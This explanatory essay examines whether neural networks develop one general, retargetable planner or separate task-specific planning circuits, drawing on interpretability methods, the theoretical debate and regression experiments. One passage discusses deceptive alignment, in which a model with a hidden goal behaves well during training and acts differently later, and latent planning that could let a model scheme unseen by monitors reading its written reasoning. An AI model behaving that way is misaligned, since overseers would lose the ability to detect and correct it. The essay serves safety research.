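# Whether task-specific planning circuits merge into shared general machinery as neural networks grow

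## Features, circuits and planners: what merging would mean

Planning means working out which steps will lead to a goal, and in what order. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, produce text one small piece at a time, but some select a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Training could produce this ability by building separate machinery for each kind of task, such as grammatical agreement, rhyme or computer code, or by building a single planner that takes the current goal as an input. Researchers don't yet know whether separate planners merge into a single one as networks grow and train on more varied tasks.

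Most of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines and alters a trained network's internal numbers to work out how it computes its outputs. For example, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave language models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant". English requires "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that reliably picks the right article must take account of a noun it has not yet written.

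### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the running vector at each token position as a "residual stream". Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. A result from an early layer therefore stays available to every later one, unless some layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives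 it of coming next.

Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, while MLP blocks process information within a single position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from this division. An MLP block maps the stream vector onto a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds the result back to the stream. In the accountant prompt, attention heads could carry "financial" and "records" forward to the position of "is", where MLP blocks could turn the combination into a profession.

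Components are coarse units: an attention head or a whole MLP block counts as one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared models with roughly two to four billion parameters each. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Features and circuits

Neurons are much finer units, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that responds to one recognisable concept. For example, an accountant feature would be active on text about accountants and inactive on nearly everything else.

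One explanation for the muddle at the level of neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of some features must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks but left open how far it carries over to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. The reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², so rare features can share space with few errors. Reading the features this accurately requires a nonlinear rule, because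 the best linear readout of h recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

Superposition complicates any comparison between tasks. Two tasks that share no features can still use the same neuron, and a single feature can spread over many neurons.

Researchers can find features with a transcoder, an auxiliary model that imitates an MLP block using few active, interpretable features. It takes the block's input vector h, computes a much longer vector of feature activations z = f(W₁h + b₁), and predicts the block's output as W₂z + b₂, where f is a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the values of W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ and pushes most entries of z to zero on any given input. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features per block. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most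 strongly and the vocabulary items whose logits it raises.

The imitation is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with the features of a transcoder variant in which each feature can feed every later layer. The resulting model's top choice of next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back what the features miss as an error term, which makes the outputs match exactly. The two models may still reach those outputs by different mechanisms, so the researchers check their findings by perturbing features in the original model. The method also treats the attention patterns as given, so it can trace what information a head moved but not why the head moved it.

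A circuit is the set of neurons or features, and the connections between them, that causes a particular behaviour. In a simplified circuit for the accountant prompt, features for financial records activate an accountant feature at the position of "is". That feature activates others that promote "an", and these raise the logit of "an" above that of "a".

### Probes, ablation and patching

The easiest way to look for a plan is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information out of activations. A probe might predict "accountant" from the residual stream at "is". If it did, that would show that the stream encodes the word, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a plan is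 absent, since a linear probe can miss features that a nonlinear one would recover, as in the two-feature example.

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The first requires that activations carry some information about the feature, and the second that a stated kind of decoder can recover its value accurately. The third requires identifying the feature's actual direction, and the fourth requires a reconstruction that can replace the activations without changing what the model does. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route, and the sixth requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A claim that a circuit plans needs at least the fifth level, so a good probe, which reaches only the second, is not enough to establish it.

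Ablation is the bluntest intervention: the researcher switches off part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and sees which behaviour suffers. If zeroing the accountant feature makes "an" less likely, the feature was contributing to the choice. Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces an activation in one run with that from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which would apply to the accountant prompt like this:

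1. Run the model on "Someone who heals sick pets is", where the expected article is "a", and save its activations.
2. Run the accountant prompt, but overwrite one chosen part, such as the output of a single MLP block, with the saved activation.
3. Compare the logits of "a" and "an" with those from an undisturbed run.
4. Repeat for every other part of interest.

Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and call for an article, so a shift from "an" to "a" points to parts that represent the profession. This test would miss a part that represents only the need for an article, because that part would have no effect on the result.

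The direction of the patch also matters. Patching activations from the wrong prompt into the right one tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one repairs the behaviour. If the job needs both heads, removing one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not repair it. The first case occurs in real models, where backup heads take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an example where the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an ablation can make an important part look minor.

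### Comparing two circuits

Once researchers have a circuit for each of two tasks, they can count the units the circuits share. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared units divided by the number in either circuit:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap equals 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. A raw value means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a network has N units and each circuit is a random set containing a fraction f of them. On average the two sets share f²N units and together cover 2fN − f²N. Dividing the first by the second gives a chance overlap of about f/(2 − f), which grows with circuit size, from 0.005 when each circuit holds 1% of the units to 0.053 when each holds 10%.

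Jaccard values are also smaller than the fraction of units that circuits share. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their units, then J = s/(2 − s), so s = 2J/(1 + J). A Jaccard overlap of 0.145 therefore means that the circuits share 0.29/1.145, or about a quarter, of their units.

Both corrections matter for real measurements. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each of 46 tasks in six large models. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, such as two kinds of formal reasoning, and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains shared about sixty times as many neurons as expected by chance.

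That comparison somewhat overstates the result, because important neurons are not spread evenly through a network. Han and colleagues found that the important neurons for all four of their domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. If every candidate neuron were in the same quarter of the network, the chance level would rise roughly fourfold, to 0.2%. The problem is worse for components. In one model that Li and Subramani studied, MLP blocks are about 4% of all components but up to 41% of a circuit, so two circuits can overlap heavily just because both contain most of the MLP blocks. A fair baseline would use random sets with the same mix of layers and component types as the real circuits.

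An overlap of 1 is also an unrealistic ceiling. Researchers usually find circuits with attribution methods, which quickly estimate the effect of patching each unit, for all units at once. When Li and Subramani ran two such methods on the same task, the circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Some of the apparent difference between two tasks' circuits may therefore come from the search method.

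Counting units also doesn't show whether one circuit could perform the other's task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) pairs the count with a functional test. The model runs on task A, but only the connections in task B's circuit carry the correct activations; the others carry activations from a corrupted prompt. If the model still behaves as it normally does on task A, B's circuit is enough for A, even if the two circuits share few connections.

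Specificity measures how much more a task's performance drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. Li and Subramani compute it as a difference in accuracy. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 40 percentage points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 10 points on average, specificity is 30 points. A specificity near zero means the addition circuit is about as important to addition as the other tasks' circuits are.

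### Forward planning, backward planning and retargetable planners

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing latent planning, meaning planning that it does not spell out in its text, only if it meets two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the earlier words so that they lead up to the later one.

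A model can plan forward without planning backward. When completing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later, which is forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model probably doesn't use its representation of Austin to choose "is", as backward planning would require. In the accountant prompt, the choice of "an" does depend on the word that follows. If the accountant feature causes the model to write "an" as well as "accountant", the model is planning both forward and backward. Hanna and Ameisen found features of this kind in Qwen-3 models.

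Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to address the objection that a model might store "an accountant" as a single long word, which would leave nothing to plan. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model must choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number 1. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a unit.

Both tasks involve looking only one word ahead, toward a goal of one fixed type. A retargetable planner, by contrast, would be a single mechanism that takes any goal from a broad range as input and returns a plan for it. This definition follows johnswentworth (2022). *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that training favours such a mechanism. The post's simplest example is a route-finding algorithm such as A*, which uses the same procedure for any start and end point on a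 map. The planner does not have to solve every possible problem, which no efficient procedure could do.

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the post, objected that the definition seems to include the standard matrix formula for fitting a line to data, which returns an answer for any data set without comparing proposals. The accountant circuit raises a similar difficulty. If it picks the right article for any noun, it is retargetable within its own small task. So it matters more whether a mechanism also works with goals from other tasks, such as a rhyme to reach or a value that a program must return.

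### Four arrangements

Two planning tasks, such as choosing an article and choosing a verb, could relate to each other inside a network in four ways.

They could have separate circuits with different units and procedures. For instance, the article circuit might work back from the upcoming noun, while the verb circuit might use memorised pairs of numbers.

The two circuits could follow a shared template, with different neurons carrying out the same sequence of steps in each task. Both would first activate a feature for the planned word, then use that feature to promote the function word that agrees with the planned word. The network would in effect have learned the same procedure twice. Hanna and Ameisen describe their findings in similar terms, as a recurring motif without a unified mechanism.

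They could share units that do the same job in both tasks but don't form a whole planner. For example, a single attention head might bring the description forward to the last position in both prompts, while the steps that turn a planned word into a choice of function word remain separate.

Or both tasks could use one retargetable planner. The same units would take in "accountant" in one case and "1" in another, and compute what must come before it. Only this would be a full merger. Shared parts are a partial merger, and a shared template involves no merging of machinery.

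Real circuits do not always fit into one of these classes. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied tasks that require moving one or two steps around a cycle, such as the weekdays, months or musical notes. In one layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they searched for a small set of MLP neurons sufficient for each task. The sets for seven task families had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.122, which for sets of equal size means that about a fifth of each is shared. They then ran the model on one task, switched off the neurons found for another, and filled in the values those neurons take during that other task. When both tasks called for the same step, such as two places forward, the transplant restored 65.1 percentage points more of the lost performance than a transplant carrying a different step.

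These circuits use mostly separate neurons, but one circuit can still use signals from another. They therefore share more than a template, since two circuits could follow the same steps while encoding their results in incompatible ways. They don't amount to a shared planner, though, because moving around a cycle is arithmetic rather than planning. Nearly all the evidence comes from a single model.

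Low overlap is also ambiguous because a shared planner could still draw on separate knowledge of each domain. As johnswentworth points out, the rules of thumb that make planning efficient tend to depend on the environment much more than on the particular goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in planning a drive between almost any two towns but not in moderating an online debate. A network with one planner would still need to store facts about roads and debates separately, and a search for either task's circuit would find both the planner and that task's facts. Suppose the planner makes up a tenth of each of two equal-sized circuits, and they share nothing else. Their Jaccard overlap is then 0.1/1.9, or 0.053, the same as expected for two random circuits that each contain 10% of the network. High overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. Li and Subramani warn that a component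 may appear in two circuits simply because every task needs it.

The arrangement that networks develop matters for the debate over deceptive alignment, a hypothesised failure in which a model with a hidden goal behaves well during training because doing so serves that goal for the time being. Some arguments that this could happen depend on the model having a general planner that can be pointed at a hidden goal. A model with such a planner that acquired an unwanted goal would need no new machinery to work out that it should cooperate for now and act differently later. Some arguments on the other side depend on the model being a bundle of narrow heuristics, each tied to the task that produced it, with no shared planner that could serve a hidden goal. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan within its activations could scheme without alerting monitors that watch only its written reasoning.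 A shared planner would not by itself make a model deceptive, since the model would still have to acquire a hidden goal. It might even help with safety, and johnswentworth lists redirecting a model's search process toward a chosen goal as a possible alignment strategy.

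## Arguments that training should or should not produce one general planner

Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its error on the training data. This error depends on the network's outputs, not on how it computes them. Many settings of the weights can fit the same data, some with separate planning circuits and some with a shared planner, so the theoretical debate is about which kind gradient descent is more likely to reach.

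### Planning with constraints

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, made a detailed case for a single planner in 2022. He had noticed that many people picture planning as "babble and prune": propose complete plans, score them and keep the best. This is so slow on large problems that they doubt training would produce it. Wentworth argues that people plan differently, and gives the example of a trip to the grocery store:

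1. There are a dozen stores in different places, so the choice of store can wait.
2. The calendar is nearly full, so look for a free slot first.
3. Pick a store close to whatever comes before or after that slot.
4. Frozen food has to go straight home, so choose a slot just before going home, probably late in the day.

The shopper applies the tightest constraint first, and each constraint rules out a large group of plans. The shopper settles details such as the exact route last, without ever comparing two complete trips.

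Looking only at the calendar is an example of problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, the shortest path without the walls is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a reasonable guide to which corridor to try first. Efficient planning needs rules of thumb like this, called heuristics. Relaxation lets a general planner generate them as needed. If it had to store a separate set for every task, it would be little more compact than a collection of narrow planners.

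Stored heuristics can also work for many goals, because an environment's constraints stay much the same from one goal to the next. For example, someone short of time can start by checking their calendar whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a workout.

Leon Lang, commenting on the post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since a planner needs a good way of dividing a problem into constraints before it can drop any. Lang also asked whether solving the smaller problems still requires trying out candidates. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in breaking the big problem down. Relaxation proves that general methods for producing heuristics exist, but not that gradient descent would find one.

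### Why compactness might favour one planner

Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to produce one general planner. First, training data contain a wide variety of problems, so a network needs general abilities to do well. Second, training tends to find compact solutions. A solution that depends on fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible weight settings and gradient descent is more likely to find it. Together these pressures favour a few general components over many specialised ones.

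Whether a general planner is more compact than a set of narrow circuits can depend on the number of tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a narrow planning circuit needs 600 weights for each task, while a general planner needs 10,000 weights plus 100 for each task to put its goal into the right form. For N tasks the totals are 600N and 10,000 + 100N, so the narrow circuits are more compact below 20 tasks and the planner is more compact above that. At 100 tasks the totals are 60,000 and 20,000. If each weight in use has to lie within a particular tenth of its range, the planner then occupies 10^40,000 times as much of parameter space as the narrow circuits. If the volume argument is sound, an effect of that size would outweigh almost every other influence on what training produces.

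Compactness alone would favour any general mechanism, including one with a fixed goal. Wentworth uses recursion to argue that the mechanism would also be retargetable. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle breaks down into shorter routes, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, which are also route-finding problems. A mechanism that accepts any start and end point can solve both the full route and the shorter ones. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, likewise expect that even a system trained on a single goal could benefit from a planner that accepts many, because subproblems have their own goals.

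Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Wentworth's post, gave a reason to expect generality that does not depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face situations for which they cannot have memorised an answer, and if failure is fatal, this pushes them towards generality. Ruthenis saw a similar pressure in machine learning when developers avoid repeating training examples, and a much stronger one when selection favours success in entirely new environments. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

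New examples of a familiar task may do little to merge a language model's planners. A narrow circuit for choosing between "a" and "an" can handle a sentence about an accountant that the model has never seen. New kinds of task favor planning that works across tasks much more strongly.

The compactness argument goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which discusses mesa-optimizers, learned algorithms that themselves search for good outputs. One of its examples is a system trained on a single long maze. A program that can solve any maze is fairly short to describe, while a list of every turn in the long maze is not. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver from just that one maze.

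Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of the effect of variety. An environment contains N problems, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P units of optimisation to spend. It costs f(x) units to build a planner that contributes x units to whichever problem it faces, and training divides the remainder equally among the N problems. Each problem therefore receives

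(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible. If f is smooth and increasingly steep, the best x satisfies f′(x) = N, as long as the budget allows it. In other words, the planner is worth improving until one more unit of planning costs as much as giving one more unit to each problem separately.

The model allows either a gradual or a sudden shift, depending on the shape of f. With f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the shift is gradual. The best x is 5 for 10 problems, 50 for 100, and 100 for 200 or more, at which point the planner uses the whole budget. With f(x) = 50x, the shift is sudden. The planner is not worth building for fewer than 50 problems and uses the whole budget for more than 50.

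Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications. The most important one for merging is the assumption that the narrow policies have nothing in common. If tasks share parts, training on one also improves the others, so a general planner offers less of an advantage. Shared parts could therefore remove much of the pressure toward a full merger.

### Small weights and short programs

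In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov challenged the compactness argument. The usual measure of a program's simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the same thing, and it ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program possible, but it is too slow to be practical.

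A neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagined one with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation such a network uses to compare options is unavailable for a better direct policy. He thought that training might well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics instead of a search.

Vendrov also thinks that training favours a different kind of simplicity, small weights rather than short descriptions. Weight decay, a common part of training, steadily shrinks the weights and so favours networks with a small sum of squared weights (a low L2 norm). These networks are not always the simplest to describe. For example, if two neurons carry the same signal, the next layer can receive it through one weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squares, or through two weights of ½, which add ¼ + ¼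 = ½. Weight decay favours the two smaller weights, although the single weight is simpler to describe.

But weight decay can also favour sharing. Ten copies of a circuit incur ten times the penalty of one, so weight decay puts some pressure on a network to reuse a circuit that several tasks need. Vendrov himself cited a case in which weight decay slowly selected a general algorithm over memorised answers.

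Vendrov also doubted the volume argument in his comment on Wentworth's post. He argued that if most of a large model's weights were free to vary, developers should be able to distil it, meaning train a much smaller model to imitate it. One would then expect to shrink a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. He put the practical limit at about a factor of two before performance drops dramatically, but cited no measurement.

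In the discussion under his own post, he gave a counterexample, a model that consists of a single square matrix. In general, no description of what the matrix does is shorter than the matrix itself. Some matrices are simpler, such as those that discard part of the input, but a random matrix is almost certainly not one of them. Similarly, a compact planner could fill far more of parameter space than any one bundle of heuristics and still be unlikely, because there are so many possible bundles. In the made-up example, 10^40,000 equally good bundles would be enough to cancel the planner's advantage.

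Lucius Bushnaq replied to the point about distillation that a solution with half its directions free would already be very broad. A free direction may also involve changing many weights together, in which case half the weights can't just be deleted. Bushnaq also sketched a link between the two kinds of simplicity. The curvature of the error around a solution determines roughly how far the weights can move before performance suffers. In networks with more weights than they need to fit the data, Bushnaq said, this curvature depends on the number and size of the network's independent features, and fewer, smaller features make the solution broader. Bushnaq expected a penalty on large weights to push the same way, by limiting how much information parts of the network exchange.

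Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if the two pressures turned out to be roughly equivalent. Bushnaq was summarising unpublished mathematics, and was unsure whether the resulting measure matched Kolmogorov complexity exactly. If the sketch is right, gradient descent should more easily reach a network that reuses features across tasks than one with a new set for each task. That supports shared parts more directly than a shared planner. The broader question was still open four years later, when *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cited some indications that modern networks favour short programs but called for research into how far they do.

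Wentworth's post changed Vendrov's mind about part of the argument. Vendrov called the existence of general methods for generating heuristics a strong reason to expect something like the route-finding algorithm A*, and said he now thought such algorithms substantially more likely, despite the computation they require. He still rejected the compactness argument, and he thought recursion would strengthen the case only for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and not for transformers. His original post had already made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

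Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly because they used "search" differently. Vendrov meant evaluating many candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth meant any retargetable planner, however it works inside. The grocery shopper barely searches in Vendrov's sense but clearly does in Wentworth's. Vendrov's argument about computation therefore counts mainly against babble and prune, and a retargetable planner that works through constraints might avoid much of that computation.

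### What a general planner would cost

Even an efficient planner needs several steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Within a single pass, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, and each layer has its own weights. As NicholasKees and janus point out, this caps the number of serial steps, and training must build a subroutine separately in every layer that uses it. If the 10,000-weight planner in the earlier example carries out only one step and a typical plan takes eight, the network needs 80,000 weights for planning, and the break-even point rises from 20 tasks to 160. A narrow circuit that searches step by step has the same problem, so these constraints favour circuits that skip the steps with a shortcut.

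This limit is less severe for models that write out their reasoning, because each token they produce becomes input to the next pass, which reuses the same weights. Hubinger and colleagues expected models that can save and recall intermediate results to be more likely to learn search, since this ability gives an algorithm more time to run. Recurrent networks have this ability built in. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes much of the planning algorithm that one recurrent network learned for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but cautions that a transformer might learn a different one.

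Planning is also wasteful when the answer is already known. A chess program can work out a good opening move or look it up in a stored list, and the lookup takes more memory but less computation. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a penalty on description length favours learned search, while a penalty on running time works against it. Looking up an answer instead of planning doesn't make an ordinary transformer faster, because every token goes through all its layers, but it leaves more of the network free for other work.

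Shortcuts help most on common cases, so a network might use heuristics for those and a planner for the rest. Wentworth himself expects general planners to store solutions to subproblems that come up often. Researchers who test only easy, frequent tasks could therefore find narrow circuits in a network that also contains a general planner.

Tasks that share weights can also interfere with each other. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the errors on tasks A and B, the directions in weight space that increase each error fastest. A small training step of size η on task A changes the weights by −ηg_A, which changes the error on B by about −η(g_A · g_B). If the tasks' circuits use different weights, the product is zero and the step does not affect B. If they share weights, training on A reduces the error on B when the product is positive and increases it when the product is negative. A shared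 planner is therefore easier to learn when different tasks require similar changes to its weights.

The network's organisation could reduce this interference. NicholasKees and janus compare it to good programming practice, in which each function interacts with the rest of the program through only a few inputs and outputs. The more widely a computation's dependencies spread, the more ways a change can break something. A planner that receives every goal in a standard format would be easier to change safely than several circuits that overlap haphazardly.

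Finally, gradient descent may be unable to reach a general planner, even one that would perform well once complete. Hubinger and colleagues note that training moves by small improvements, while a search algorithm may be of little use until much of it is in place. Narrow heuristics can help straight away, and once they work well, little error is left to push the network towards anything more general.

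### Between heuristics and search

Because of these limits, some researchers expect networks to fall somewhere between pure heuristics and general search. *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that a network with a limited number of steps has to approximate open-ended search with a series of heuristics, which may build up during training into better and better approximations. As the training problems become more varied, each heuristic would fit a smaller share of them, and the network would have more to gain from search.

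*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post on the same question, compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to look far ahead but whose instincts were shaped by years of slower analysis. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. The network alone still had an Elo rating of 3,055, which was strong but well below the best human players of the time. The post acknowledges that this result does not show whether the network simulates moves internally or relies on heuristics that give similar answers.

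The post makes testable predictions. It predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable items to pack within a weight limit, will not learn the standard exact methods. It also predicts that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one tree-search algorithm could handle both. One commenter disagreed about knapsack problems, expecting a network with enough layers to learn an exact method. Another argued that superposition might let a network fit copies of a search routine in every layer, if the routine helped with enough tasks. A third expected networks to have generally useful problem-solving circuits that many of their parts can use.

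A network's place on this spectrum does not show whether its planners have merged. It could search thoroughly in both chess and Go using separate machinery for each, or it could use one shared set of heuristics for both.

### Predictions for larger models and more varied training

Wentworth argues that training a network on more kinds of task should push it towards one planner. Circuits for different planning tasks should come to share the units that turn a goal into a plan, and the planner should work on goals from tasks it wasn't trained on. Wentworth also thinks that capabilities could jump when a network learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics.

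Vendrov's original argument implies that more varied training would mostly add heuristics, and that search would appear where shortcuts are scarce. In his revised view, a general planner is more plausible, but less so in transformers than in recurrent networks. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that planning will improve gradually as models become more powerful, without a clear point at which search begins, and that much of the machinery will remain specific to its context.

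The effect of size alone is less clear. Hubinger and colleagues expect a larger model to be more likely to find a learned search algorithm, because it can represent more algorithms. More layers would also allow more serial steps. But they also argue that limited capacity forces a network to compress, and growth relaxes that pressure by making room for more separate circuits. A larger model trained on the same few tasks could therefore share less planning machinery across them than a small one. To separate the effect of task variety from that of size, an experiment would have to add training tasks while keeping the network the same size.

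## When small transformers switch from stored solutions to a general algorithm

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind using regression problems instead of planning problems. They trained transformers of the same size on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million, and compared each one with two algorithms. One algorithm relies on a stored list of the training tasks, while the other can solve any task of the same type. Both have exact formulas, so the comparison is much more precise than any yet possible for planning in a language model.

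### Two ways to solve a regression task

Each task is a vector w of eight numbers. An example consists of an input x, also eight numbers, and a target y, the dot product w · x plus random noise. The transformer reads up to 16 examples that share the same w, and predicts each target from its input and the examples before it. The prompt doesn't include w, so the transformer has to infer the task from the examples. Learning a task this way, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

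During training, every prompt uses one of M fixed vectors, with fresh inputs and noise. A transformer could therefore store the M vectors and work out which of them the prompt is using. The best way to do this is to take a weighted average:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here ŵ is the estimate of the hidden vector, Eᵢ is the total squared error of stored task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and a task that fits the examples badly gets a weight close to 0. No method has a lower average error on the training tasks.

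The alternative is ridge regression, which keeps no list:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the column of their targets, and I is the identity matrix. The formula is the usual one for fitting a line to data, plus a term that pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. Raventós and colleagues drew their M training vectors at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and ridge regression is the best possible method for estimating a new vector from that distribution.

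The two methods give different answers on an unseen task. Suppose each task is a single number w, the stored tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and the prompt comes from a new task, w = 2. After one noiseless example with x = 1 and y = 2, the squared errors of the stored tasks are 1 and 9. Their weights are proportional to e⁻² and e⁻¹⁸, so the weighted average is almost exactly 1, and further examples cannot raise it above 1. Ridge regression gives 2/1.25 = 1.6 after one example and 8/4.25, or about 1.88, after four copies of it.

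### The threshold

The main model used by Raventós and colleagues had eight layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers. When they trained it on up to about 64 tasks, its errors closely matched those of the weighted average. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. The weighted average also approaches ridge regression as the number of training tasks grows, because a large enough set contains something close to any new task, but the transformer came close to it with far fewer.

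To locate the switch, the researchers held the number of tasks fixed and trained on more examples of each. Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra training moved the network towards the weighted average. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the weighted average has the lowest possible training error. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold. A smaller model, with four layers and a stream of 64 numbers, switched at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

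Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network still stores its tasks, but too imprecisely to tell them apart. They replaced each stored task in the weighted average with a blurred cloud, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred average. They also found that networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-error region of weight space as networks trained on unlimited tasks. High-error barriers separated both from networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks, which suggests that the networks trained on fewer tasks learned a different kind of solution, not just a less accurate version of the same one.

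The number of tasks needed was modest compared with the number possible. When the researchers increased the length of w from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, from about 16,000 to about 65,000 tasks, while the space a stored list would have to cover grew exponentially. With about a million training tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression at all three lengths, but the weighted average fell further behind as w got longer.

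Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, as a compression argument would predict, so larger versions relied on stored solutions for longer. Widening the main model made no difference. Increasing weight decay lowered the threshold, which fits the idea that penalizing large weights encourages sharing, but it also made the models less accurate.

### Limited capacity or a race between circuits

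The switch might happen because the network runs out of room to store tasks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this explanation with a simpler problem. Their network reads 100 items, each labeled plus or minus, then one more item whose label it must predict. The last item is always a copy of one of the first 100, so the network can either find the match and copy its label, or ignore the prompt and remember the label from training.

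Testing the network on new items shows whether it can copy from the prompt, since it cannot have memorised them, and testing it on training items with no match in the prompt shows whether it has memorised. When trained on far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorised and never learned to copy. With far more, it copied and did not memorise. Near 10,000, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, and nearly every run ended up with one solution rather than a mixture.

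Nguyen and Reddy explained this with a stripped-down model in which an MLP memorises, an attention head copies, and the network adds their outputs. Two numbers describe the head: β, which determines how strongly it attends to the matching item, and a, which determines how much the copied label affects the answer. Early in training they change at the following rates:

da/dt = (c₁/n)(e^β − c₂a)

dβ/dt = (c₁/n) a e^β

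Here n is the number of labelled items in the prompt, and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on what the MLP has memorised. Because n is large, the head learns slowly at first. But β and a each grow faster as the other gets larger, so copying appears suddenly after a long plateau.

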